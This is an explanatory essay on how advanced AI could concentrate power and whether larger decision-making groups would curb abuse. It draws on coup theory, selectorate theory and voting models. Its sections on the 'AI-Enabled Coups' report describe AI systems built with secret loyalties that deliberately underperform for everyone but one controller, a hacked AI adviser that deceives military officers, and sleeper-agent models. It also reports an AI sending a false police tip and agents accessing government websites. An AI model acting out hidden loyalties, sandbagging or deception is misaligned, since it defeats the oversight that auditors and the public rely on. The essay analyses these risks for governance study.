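# Concentration of power under advanced AI, and whether a wider group of decision-makers would prevent its abuse

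## What power concentration means and what it would mean to widen control

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to fight wars, collect taxes and run offices, and their power has been limited because these people can refuse, stall or bargain. Advanced artificial intelligence could weaken that limit by doing their work. One proposed safeguard is to give more people a real say over the most capable AI systems, on the view that a larger group would be less likely to turn those systems against everyone else.

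### Power, checks and abuse

Power here means power over people. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber and define it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "power-over" and distinguishes it from "power-to", the ability to produce an effect. A laboratory that uses AI to find a new drug gains power-to, and it also gains power-over if it can dictate terms to the governments whose hospitals need the drug.

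The definition depends on what "without effective check" means. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, sorts the existing checks into formal ones (law and elections), checks on hard power (money and armed force are spread across many hands, so rivals can push back) and soft ones (people can find things out, and truth often persuades better than lies). Eroding one kind makes the others easier to erode. For example, a government that controls what voters learn has less to fear from an election. By this measure, the present world is very unequal but still some distance from the extreme. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but also that over two billion live in electoral democracies and that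 no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Power concentration in the ordinary sense does not need to last, so a group that decided everything for two years and then lost power would count. Any cutoff for "a few" people is arbitrary; the forum writer nonplus (2026) uses fewer than 25 in *Paths to extreme power concentration*.

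Power can become concentrated without anyone planning it. Sometimes a faction, meaning people who act together to gain control at the expense of the rest, sets out to take power, but competition or rapid change sometimes produces the same result. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* treats these as two ends of a spectrum. It also distinguishes concentration from a shift of power to many AI systems, which leaves no human holding power. Widening the group of human decision-makers addresses the cases where people still hold power.

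Abuse is the use of control over AI to dominate, dispossess or silence others. It differs from concentration of power, since a few people could in principle rule everyone else kindly. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt that they would. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers would face no consequences for abandoning other people's interests once those became inconvenient. However, rulers who cannot lose power no longer need censorship or torture to keep it, though spite or fanaticism could still lead them to abuse it. These arguments all concern rulers' motives, and 80,000 Hours describes the reasoning as more brittle than the intuition that a handful of people should not control the future.

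One objection to concentrated power applies even if nobody abuses it. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that with fewer powerholders, fewer value systems would probably shape the future. The essay grants that variety among powerholders has costs, but argues that it also lets people with different values trade concessions and plausibly improves moral reflection.

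The deciding group is the people or bodies who must agree on how to direct the most capable AI systems. Its members can abuse their power against outsiders, but they can also turn on each other. A purge is the removal of some members by the others. Suppose seven people control an AI system. If they strip everyone else of property, all seven may profit, and the group stays the same size. If four of them lock out the other three, only the four stand to gain, and the next decision requires fewer people to agree, though outsiders may not notice any change at first. Some removals are fair, such as when a member has broken rules that all the members accepted, but even these reduce whatever protection the group's size gave.

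### Who directs the most capable systems now

No single group currently makes the decisions about advanced AI. The head and board of each leading company direct that company's systems, and in the United States the federal government mostly lets them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company were working on voluntary schemes to police themselves, with President Trump's approval. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that under the commitment industry executives signed at the White House on 29 September, the companies' own boards handle audits, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The federal government still claims some authority. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia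 police, the White House told AI companies to report security incidents and remedy any harm, a process that Trump's Super Intelligence Force called "not optional". But a duty to report incidents gives the government no say in what a company trains next. In an opinion piece, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa ask why the decision on how fast to proceed rests largely inside firms that compete for capital and strategic advantage.

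### Three things that widening can mean

To widen control, in the strict sense, is to add members with real power of decision to the deciding group. People who call for wider control may have any of three changes in mind:

1. More members must agree before a shared system acts.
2. More parties each hold a capable system of their own.
3. More people's interests count, although those people do not decide.

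Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described something close to a shared system. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian news report that relies on the website Moneywise, he told staff in a memo that he could accept a joint global laboratory that would carry out all AI research, development and release. The report likens it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. (He could also accept an independent global authority over the industry. He called control by one company terrible.)

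A joint laboratory would widen control only if its members had power over what it did. That power depends on the decision threshold, which is the number or share of members who must agree before the group can act. In a group of ten, a threshold of ten gives each member a veto, while a threshold of one lets any member use the system without the other nine being able to stop it.

Seats and votes may not be enough either. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government places all American AI development under a nine-seat Oversight Council of officials and executives. A company called Apex AI obtains three of the seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and a second firm draft most proposals and evaluate the options, and the two firms' security protocols determine what information reaches the other members.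 The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows why the definition of widening control requires real decision-making power. Members who see only what a rival's software selects can vote but have little real influence over the decision.

If separate AI systems protect people, they do so by giving more parties the means to act independently. Among possible remedies, 80,000 Hours lists data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would let more countries run advanced AI on their own machines. Such a country would gain no veto over what an American company does with its models, but it would have some means to resist, to check what others tell it, and to carry on if they cut it off. This protection depends heavily on who owns the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, three companies control over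 two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a party that holds a copy of a powerful model may still depend on one of them to run it at scale.

Spreading capable systems also has disadvantages. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer would have no competitor to race against, and that it would be easier to keep AI from people who want to build biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could lead to catastrophe, considers whether anyone could monitor widely held capabilities effectively, and concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe. According to this analysis, the consequences depend on whether decision-makers are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions.

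Companies have lately been offering the third change, in which more people's interests count. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The people such a fund helped might gain a great deal, but they would have no more say than before over what Anthropic trains or releases. Benefits can be shared widely while power stays concentrated, although *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" under a single heading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which voters elect whichever candidate offers the nicest material rewards and are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

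Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* disagreed about whether the people in control would keep sharing wealth with the public. One pointed to Norway, which grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy that shares its wealth, but conceded that this was a single case and that oil makes up far less of Norway's economy than AI might of a future one. Another expected the public's allowance to buy less and less as the people in control found uses for the money that they considered more worthwhile. The worry behind this second view is that people who can neither withhold work nor fight have no way to defend their share. That is a reason to want a say in decisions as well as a share of the wealth, so "widening" without further qualification means adding decision-makers, whether they control a common system or one of their own.

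A fourth way to widen control, weaker than the others, is consultation without a veto. The deciding group asks outsiders for their views, through an advisory board or a citizens' panel, but is free to ignore them. Advice can change minds, and a public hearing can bring out facts that the deciders would rather keep quiet. But the pressure to listen comes from courts, elections, strikes, or rivals who might act on what came out. Without that pressure, the group loses nothing by ignoring the advice, however long it goes on consulting, whereas a company that has handed over shares has at least given up ownership of them.

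### Two questions about a larger group

Whether a larger group would abuse power less than a small one is a separate question from whether it would stay large. A council of a hundred might treat the public fairly for a year before thirty of its members took over the AI systems. A cartel of fifty might hold together for decades because its members shared what they took from everyone else.

Researchers can use formal models to identify the conditions under which a group restrains itself or falls apart, given assumptions about what its members want and can do. To test whether real people want those things, researchers run experiments in which they vary a group's size or rules and observe what changes. These experiments usually have small stakes and short sessions. When AI agents take the place of people, it is also uncertain whether they behave as people would.

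Many groups in history held real power for years, with lives at stake. But nobody assigned their sizes at random, so a large group that behaved well may have done so for some other reason, such as wealth or an older tradition of law. Every one of them also needed human soldiers and officials. Stead and Hobbs list a leader's reliance on a ruling coalition among the things that AI could weaken, so it is uncertain how far the old patterns would carry over. Current practice in AI companies and governments is more directly relevant. Researchers can observe who holds which powers and whether they use them, but not how the same people would act with a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to overcome all rivals combined, because no one is known to have one.

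### The assumption of obedient AI

Most of the argument about concentration assumes that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* makes this assumption but calls it "a tall ask". It is also a condition of nonplus's estimate, which gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and AI systems do what their controllers intend. The numbers are best read as one person's considered judgement, since nonplus describes them as gut estimates mixed with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

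Today's systems do not meet the assumption. One example is the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Görgen also cites OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

There are still two reasons to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI will be obedient. The first is that this isolates the danger that widening control is supposed to reduce. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, compares two dangers from superhuman AI. In one, the AI has its own aims and seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them. The number of people who share control matters mainly in the second case, because an AI that ignores its controllers will ignore ten of them as readily as two. The second reason is that obedient AI makes for a harder test. A perfectly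 obedient machine would follow an order to fire on a crowd that a soldier might refuse, so a safeguard that worked even under this assumption would not depend on machines refusing orders.

The assumption that AI will obey its operators probably overstates the danger in one respect. 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubt whether AI will obey them would be less willing to try to seize power with it, because it might turn on them. Developers could also deliberately build AI that doesn't always obey. The LessWrong post proposes systems that put the law ahead of their operators' orders, which might refuse an unlawful order even from a small group in full possession of them.

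## Why advanced AI could let a small faction take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report written for the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that power is spread through society, even under dictators, because rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers. They expect AI to end this dependence once it can outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and run robots in place of soldiers. The AI that existed when they wrote was far less capable.

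One person's refusal often achieves little. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, but the next official in line carried it out. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode as a case of officials checking a leader. It also shows how much that check depends on what everyone else does, which matters even more to soldiers during a coup.

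### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so must guess what that will be. He rejects both the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the view that it is a sort of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

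Suppose two brigade commanders outside a capital must each decide whether to back a coup, and they cannot reach each other. If both back the plotters, the government falls without a fight, and if both stay loyal, the plotters go to prison. If they split, their men shoot at each other, which both commanders consider the worst result. Each of the first two outcomes is stable because neither commander would gain by switching alone. The commanders' opinions of the government do not determine which one occurs, since even a commander who despises the president will defend him if he expects the other brigade to do so.

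Plotters therefore try to change what officers expect of each other. In an interview quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that they have to convince each officer that the coup will succeed and that the other officers think so too. A public broadcast can do both, since everyone who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. But when the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó appealed to the army on Twitter in 2019, an officer who saw the message could not tell how many colleagues had seen it.

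The Soviet coup of 1991 fits this account. According to Singh's case study, which the historian Danny Orbach retells in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the army and the public that officers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

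Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology and to civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, both conspirators and loyalists assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the plot collapsed once it became clear that he had survived. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and made their broadcast, much as Singh would have recommended, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that shared loyalties and civilian resistance help decide what soldiers expect of each other, though soldiers still need to coordinate.

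A coup can need very few active participants. Davidson and colleagues mention one in Ghana in 1981 by ten soldiers and one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 by sixty. These worked because the rest of the army stood aside. So numbers protect against a coup largely because many armed people might intervene, and plotters have had to win them over, frighten them or confuse them.

A coup plotter who controls enough robots could skip persuading the first units to move, because the robots would follow any order without waiting to see what other units do. Human soldiers who then saw the robots take the capital would have more reason to think resistance was hopeless.

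### What a ruler has to pay supporters

A faction that seizes power must also keep it. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) analyses how leaders stay in power using two quantities. The selectorate, S, is the set of people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W may be around half of it, while a military ruler might need the support of a few dozen generals out of several thousand officers. The paper's central claim is that leaders emphasise effective public policy more when W is larger.

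Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a leader who can spend a fixed budget on programmes that help everyone or on private rewards for people with political influence. Suppose the budget is $1 billion, and hospitals and roads bought with it would be worth $300 to every citizen. Divided among 100 supporters, the money gives each of them $10 million, so they would prefer the cash, but divided among 5 million it gives each of them $200, so they would prefer the hospitals and roads. In general, supporters prefer public goods once their number exceeds the budget divided by the value of those goods to each person, which here is about 3.3 million supporters.

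The size of the selectorate, S, also matters because it determines how easily a ruler or a rival can find other supporters. In a simplified version of the model, a challenger offers to divide the whole budget, R, among a new coalition of W people drawn at random from the selectorate. A current supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place worth R/W, so defecting is worth R/S on average. The ruler can retain every supporter by paying each of them slightly more than that. These payments total about R × W/S, and the ruler keeps the rest. With a selectorate of 10,000, the ruler keeps about 99% of the budget if the coalition has 100 members and about half if it has 5,000.

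If AI takes over the work of soldiers, tax collectors and censors, anyone whose support mattered only because of that work drops out of the winning coalition (W), and the ruler can spend less on keeping support. The ruler then has less reason to provide either hospitals or private rewards. In the small coalitions the theory usually describes, a few dozen generals still get rich. But Davidson and colleagues point out that the leader of an AI-enabled coup could afterwards replace even close allies with AI, so the people who helped might lose nearly as much as the people they helped to defeat.

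This reasoning is incomplete because selectorate theory predicts how a ruler with a tiny coalition would behave, but it doesn't show that AI would produce one. The size of that coalition, W, depends on institutions as well as on who does the work. An American president with a robot army would still need votes at the next election, and W would shrink only if the president could ignore the result and nobody could enforce it. Political scientists have tested the theory only on governments that depended on human supporters.

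### Three ways around human cooperation

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors that could get a ruler, or a would-be ruler, to that point: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys the head of an institution. According to the report, this probably would not happen by default, since courts, legislators and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But leaders would push for systems that obey them, and the right behaviour is hard to specify. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some illegal orders. To prevent this, they would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is lawful,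 and armies may not want to trust them with that judgement. Human soldiers also know more about what is going on around them, whereas a machine may have only its commander's account of events.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system does its ordinary work and passes its tests while it advances their interests. A secret loyalty is harder to build than a backdoor, which makes a system misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because the system would have to pursue its hidden aim flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Davidson and colleagues describe the deception that developers could produce in April 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and they say that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would have taken so much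 technical work that somebody would have noticed. They worry that an executive could later give that work to AI systems, leaving no human colleagues to notice it.

Methods for detecting hidden loyalties would also improve. Testers could run a system on enormous numbers of inputs and examine its internal workings, and a loyalty might leave traces in the training data. The report leaves open whether detection or concealment would win in principle. According to the report, outside auditors would probably struggle in practice if they have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or if the company withholds the data and internal access they need.

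Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities nobody else has. If everyone had equally good systems, different groups could keep each other in check. But access may narrow inside a company even if nobody is planning to seize power. Companies already sometimes delay releases for safety reasons, and the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, may never reach the public. Employees have had access to powerful models because they need them for research, but that reason disappears if AI does the research instead. A chief executive could also demand an unmonitored version, citing productivity or legal liability. Davidson and colleagues add that, when they wrote, no law required companies to disclose publicly how capable their internal models were.

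Each risk factor makes the others worse. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to install secret loyalties in AI systems. Those loyalties can give him exclusive access to the systems' full capabilities, because the systems can deliberately underperform for everyone else.

### One route from start to finish

The report illustrates all three risk factors with a fictional scenario set in 2030.

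1. The US government merges advanced AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority.
2. The project builds AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that obey only him.
3. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. On the advice of an AI system that only he can use, he has his AI workforce build a secret loyalty to him into every new system, and each generation passes it on to the next.
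4. Security testers find nothing, because no outside organisation has AI that comes close to the project's.
5. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems.
6. When the president tries to widen a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots encircle the White House. The generals cannot override the machines, and he declares himself head of state.

Reeves never has to solve Singh's problem, because the people who could have stopped him, the researchers in the second step, lost their jobs before there was anything for them to refuse. He also doesn't have to want power from the beginning, since he acts at first to keep a weapon away from people he distrusts.

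The evidence for these steps varies a great deal. A US congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, so the first step has serious advocates. The sleeper agents give the third step only limited support, because hiding a goal in one model is much easier than passing it reliably through several generations of models designed by AI systems. Only argument supports that inheritance, the full replacement of researchers, and the army's decision to field large numbers of robots before anyone can check them properly. The report attributes the army's decision to military competition, which does push armies towards new weapons but may not push them to hand over command.

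If each of the last five steps in this chain had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers, as the report recommends, would interfere with the fourth and fifth steps. But a plotter could take power in other ways. A head of state could command robots openly, or a group with far better hacking tools could take over some of the army's machines and disable others. A company could also build weapons in factories with no human workers to report them.

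In another of the report's scenarios, which is close to Singh's theory, the soldiers are still human, but most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. A few high-ranking officers hack it so that it tells everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Private advice would not ordinarily work like a broadcast, because each officer couldn't tell what the others had heard, but it might if they all knew that their colleagues were asking the same system. An army with several separate advisers would be harder to fool, for much the same reason that Turkey's plotters failed with only one television station.

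### The slower loss of labour's leverage

People could also lose their influence over government over many years, without any coup. Part of that influence comes from their work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and workers can seriously reduce its income by striking. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax a few AI companies instead. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that depend on oil or mineral income to become less accountable to their citizens.

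An extension of selectorate theory describes what happens when such a government faces unrest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model a leader who fears revolution and can respond in two ways. The leader can restrict freedoms of assembly and information, which people need in order to organise, or can try to satisfy the public with more public goods. Which response the leader chooses depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. If it comes from people's work, a crackdown that disrupts their work is expensive. If it comes from data centres, that cost mostly disappears. (The application to data centres is an extrapolation, since the model concerns governments in general.)

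AI would also make it easier for governments to use powers they already have. Many of these powers go largely unused because there are too few investigators, lawyers and inspectors. A tax authority that can audit only one person in a hundred would tie up its staff if it were ordered to audit every member of the opposition. With AI auditors, it could carry out that order and still do its ordinary work. In the report's scenario of an executive coup, a head of state combines such selective enforcement with surveillance and superhuman campaign advice. His party wins landslides, he launches a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to claim emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature.

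A company might take power through economic growth. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how plausible it is, that an AI company with a monopoly could keep growing faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. For example, a company that began with 1% of an economy and grew by 50% a year, while everything else grew by 5%, would account for more than half of the economy after thirteen years. A large firm would find that growth hard to sustain, and a government would have most of those thirteen years to tax, regulate or break up the company.

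The argument from labour is probably right about the direction of change, but the change may be slower than it implies. People who cannot strike can still vote, sue and own shares. While automation is incomplete, the remaining human workers may gain leverage, because a few thousand technicians who keep the data centres running could halt a whole economy. If voters see the change coming, they can also use the leverage they still have to secure rights and property for later. But those rights would eventually depend on officials and machines that no longer needed the voters.

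### A decisive lead

All of this gets easier for a group whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could have. The research organisation Epoch AI projects that the largest AI company in 2030 will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, which would need no sleep. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumption about efficiency.

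The argument also depends on AI speeding up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart. A leader with that advantage could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their systems. If the leader were a major power, the report suggests, it might develop weapons that upset the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did.

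The 40% is one researcher's estimate. Data on the inputs to AI development lend some support to the idea that progress is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, reports that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Anthropic informally estimates a further threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training. Together, these gains multiply to more than thirty times a year. Even the growth in computing power is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022 to 2024. These figures also measure only what goes into AI, so they don't show how much further each new generation could speed up research.

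Up to 2025, there was little sign that any AI developer had a lead others could not close. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by April 2025. Epoch's data on the models that cost the most to train include four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. The cost of building a leading model was rising about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year. Groups with less money could therefore often reproduce the leaders' results one or two years later, and a group that cannot build a model may still be able to steal one. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best models with relatively little computing power.

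Davidson and colleagues accept all this but expect the number of leading developers to fall. Building the best models increasingly looks like a natural monopoly, because the upfront costs are enormous and each extra customer costs little to serve, and governments may merge projects for security. Timing matters more. A follower one or two years behind is a real competitor if progress continues at its recent pace, but is much too late if three years' progress takes four months. Close competition so far is therefore good evidence against a decisive lead today, but weaker evidence about the period after automation, when Davidson and colleagues expect the danger.

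However, a leader with a fast start would still have to do something decisive before its lead shrank. A competitor that automates its research four months later should make the same gains four months later, and it will close most of the gap once the leader's progress slows down. Better software doesn't immediately provide factories, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, which may well include new weapons. A leader who relied on hacking or persuasion could move faster, and could perhaps seize weapons that other people had already built.

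### Whether existing institutions would adapt

Each of these routes works only if courts, legislatures and armies fail to stop it, and there are reasons to expect them to succeed. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Armies are cautious about giving autonomous systems control of weapons, governments can break up monopolies, and officials could use AI to watch for the abuses that AI makes possible.

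Those who expect rapid AI progress reply that technology could speed up without people making decisions any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the paper notes, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within even twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. The paper also compares the speedup to a century in which technology arrives on its actual dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

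Institutions also follow timetables that intelligence alone cannot shorten. US rules require the Food and Drug Administration to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and in 2020 a key meeting on a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. Antitrust cases often take years. Davidson and colleagues add that a company can delay political action more easily than its opponents can start it, and that American law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively.

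The reply is strongest against institutions that have to notice a problem, debate it and then act, and much weaker against rules already in place. A requirement that several people approve any order to a large robot force works as quickly as the robots do, provided that it is built into them and nobody can quietly remove it. Speed also explains little about the slow loss of labour's leverage, which would leave legislatures years to respond. They might still fail to do so because the politicians and companies best placed to act would often gain from waiting.

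Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader determined to seize power could remove many safeguards. They still think safeguards would help, partly because one person cannot remove them all without help, and partly because some leaders would consider taking power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

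## Models of whether a larger group would use power better

The simplest argument for widening the group is that abuse becomes less likely when more people must agree to it. Suppose that an AI system acts only when all n members agree, and that each member would join in a particular abuse with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them join is pⁿ. With p at 0.3, a lone ruler commits the abuse 30% of the time, a pair 9% of the time and a group of five about 0.2% of the time. A large enough group makes the abuse unlikely even if each member would probably join in. With p at 0.9, a group of 22 agrees on the abuse less than 10% of the time.

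### How many members must agree

Unanimity has an obvious cost, because anyone who can block an abuse can also block something useful. If each of 25 members would approve an urgent security fix with probability 0.95, all of them approve it only about 28% of the time. Groups often let a majority decide instead, and then the benefit of extra members depends on p. This table gives the chance that a group commits the abuse:

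| Who must agree | p = 0.3, 5 members | p = 0.3, 25 members | p = 0.6, 5 members | p = 0.6, 25 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.2% | almost 0% | 8% | almost 0% |
| A majority | 16% | 2% | 68% | 85% |
| Any one member | 83% | almost 100% | 99% | almost 100% |

The figure of 16% is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five members are willing. In a large group, the share of willing members tends to be close to p. Adding members therefore moves the chance of abuse towards zero if p is below the share of votes that the rule requires, and towards certainty if p is above it. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about juries in 1785. A stricter rule raises the value of p below which a larger group is safer. Under a two-thirds rule with p = 0.6, the chance of abuse falls from 54% when four members of six must agree to 29% when 20 of 30 must.

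The value of p depends on the act. Very few people would join in a massacre, but many more might approve of reading the private messages of an unpopular minority. A council of 25 that votes by majority could therefore be an excellent safeguard against the massacre but more likely than a single randomly chosen ruler to approve the surveillance.

If any one member of a group can use the system alone, each added member raises the chance of misuse. If each member independently has a 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 22% in a group of 25 and 63% in a group of 100. Giving many parties their own capable systems carries this risk, though they could also use those systems to defend themselves.

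The size of the group may also change p. If an abuse brings in $1 billion, split equally, and nobody will take part for less than $50 million, a group of five will find it worthwhile and a group of 25 will not. In selectorate theory, the same dilution makes large coalitions prefer public goods. But a person who would hesitate to give the order alone may feel less responsible for one vote among 25.

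### When members think alike

All these figures assume that members decide independently. Suppose instead that with probability r either all of them would join the abuse or none would, and that otherwise they decide independently. If abuse requires unanimous agreement, its probability is then rp + (1 − r)pⁿ. The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same, so the probability never falls below rp. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.2, it is 6.2% for five members and 6.0% for five hundred.

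Some of the most worrying cases may well have a high r. *The value of moral diversity* points out that a few people who seize power together are likely to be a close-knit group from similar backgrounds, such as employees of one AI company.

People with different characters can also make the same choice because the same events affect them all. For example, 25 members might each support an abuse with probability 0.1 in an ordinary year and 0.8 in an emergency, with an emergency one year in ten. Each member's average probability of support is then 0.17. If members decided independently with that probability every year, a majority would support the abuse less than once in 10,000 years. But a majority would actually support it in almost every emergency, or about once in ten years. Requiring unanimity would prevent far more abuse, since all 25 would agree in only about 0.4% of emergencies.

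A shared AI adviser, like the hacked one in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario, could have much the same effect as an emergency. Three governments with separate sources of information might therefore protect the public better than thirty officials who read the same briefing.

### Waiting for someone else to resist

A leader may be able to abuse power without the members' consent unless someone stops him, and stopping him may be dangerous. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a model that fits this situation, the volunteer's dilemma. In his game, if at least one person makes a sacrifice, everyone in the group benefits, including those who sacrificed nothing.

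Say that resisting the leader costs a member c (a career, perhaps, or years in prison), that one resister is enough, and that if nobody resists, each member loses L, which is larger than c. Each would rather that somebody else took the risk. If the members are all alike and cannot settle in advance who will act, each stays silent with some probability s. A member who resists loses c for certain. A member who stays silent loses L only if the other n − 1 members stay silent too, which happens with probability sⁿ⁻¹. Members will sometimes resist and sometimes stay silent only if both choices cost the same on average:

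c = L × sⁿ⁻¹, so s = (c/L)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n members stay silent is sⁿ, which equals (c/L)^(n/(n−1)). If resisting harms a member a tenth as much as unopposed abuse would, each member of a pair resists 90% of the time, and the chance that neither resists is 1%. In a group of ten, each member resists about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody resists is about 8%. That chance rises towards a limit of 10% as the group grows. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, notes that resisting with this probability is the game's only equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

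*The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* finds that the dilemma persists even among close relatives, who care about each other, and that a group of intermediate size has the best chance of producing the shared benefit. If stopping a leader takes several people, a very small group may also have too few.

According to *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, raising the damage from inaction makes the group more likely to produce the shared benefit. The formula gives the same result, since making L ten times larger lowers the chance that nobody in a group of ten resists from about 8% to 0.6%. A careful leader would therefore keep the damage from each move small. Suppose a takeover would harm each member ten times as much as resisting would, and the leader divides it into ten steps that each do members no more harm than resisting. A member who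 looks only at the next step never has a reason to resist.

L also counts only what the members lose. If all the victims are outsiders, the members may lose nothing, and the model predicts no resistance from a group of any size. A strong group of insiders can even make outsiders worse off. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on dictatorships, Kaire (2026) says that when autocracies opened their economies, party officials and officers feared that new business owners or opposition leaders would force their way in. Dictators who needed these insiders' support reassured them by cracking down on the opposition, as Mexico's presidents did with opponents they had long tolerated. He reports that abuses increased in about half of all autocracies after they opened their economies. In his account, leaders with weak elites did not need to reassure them this way.

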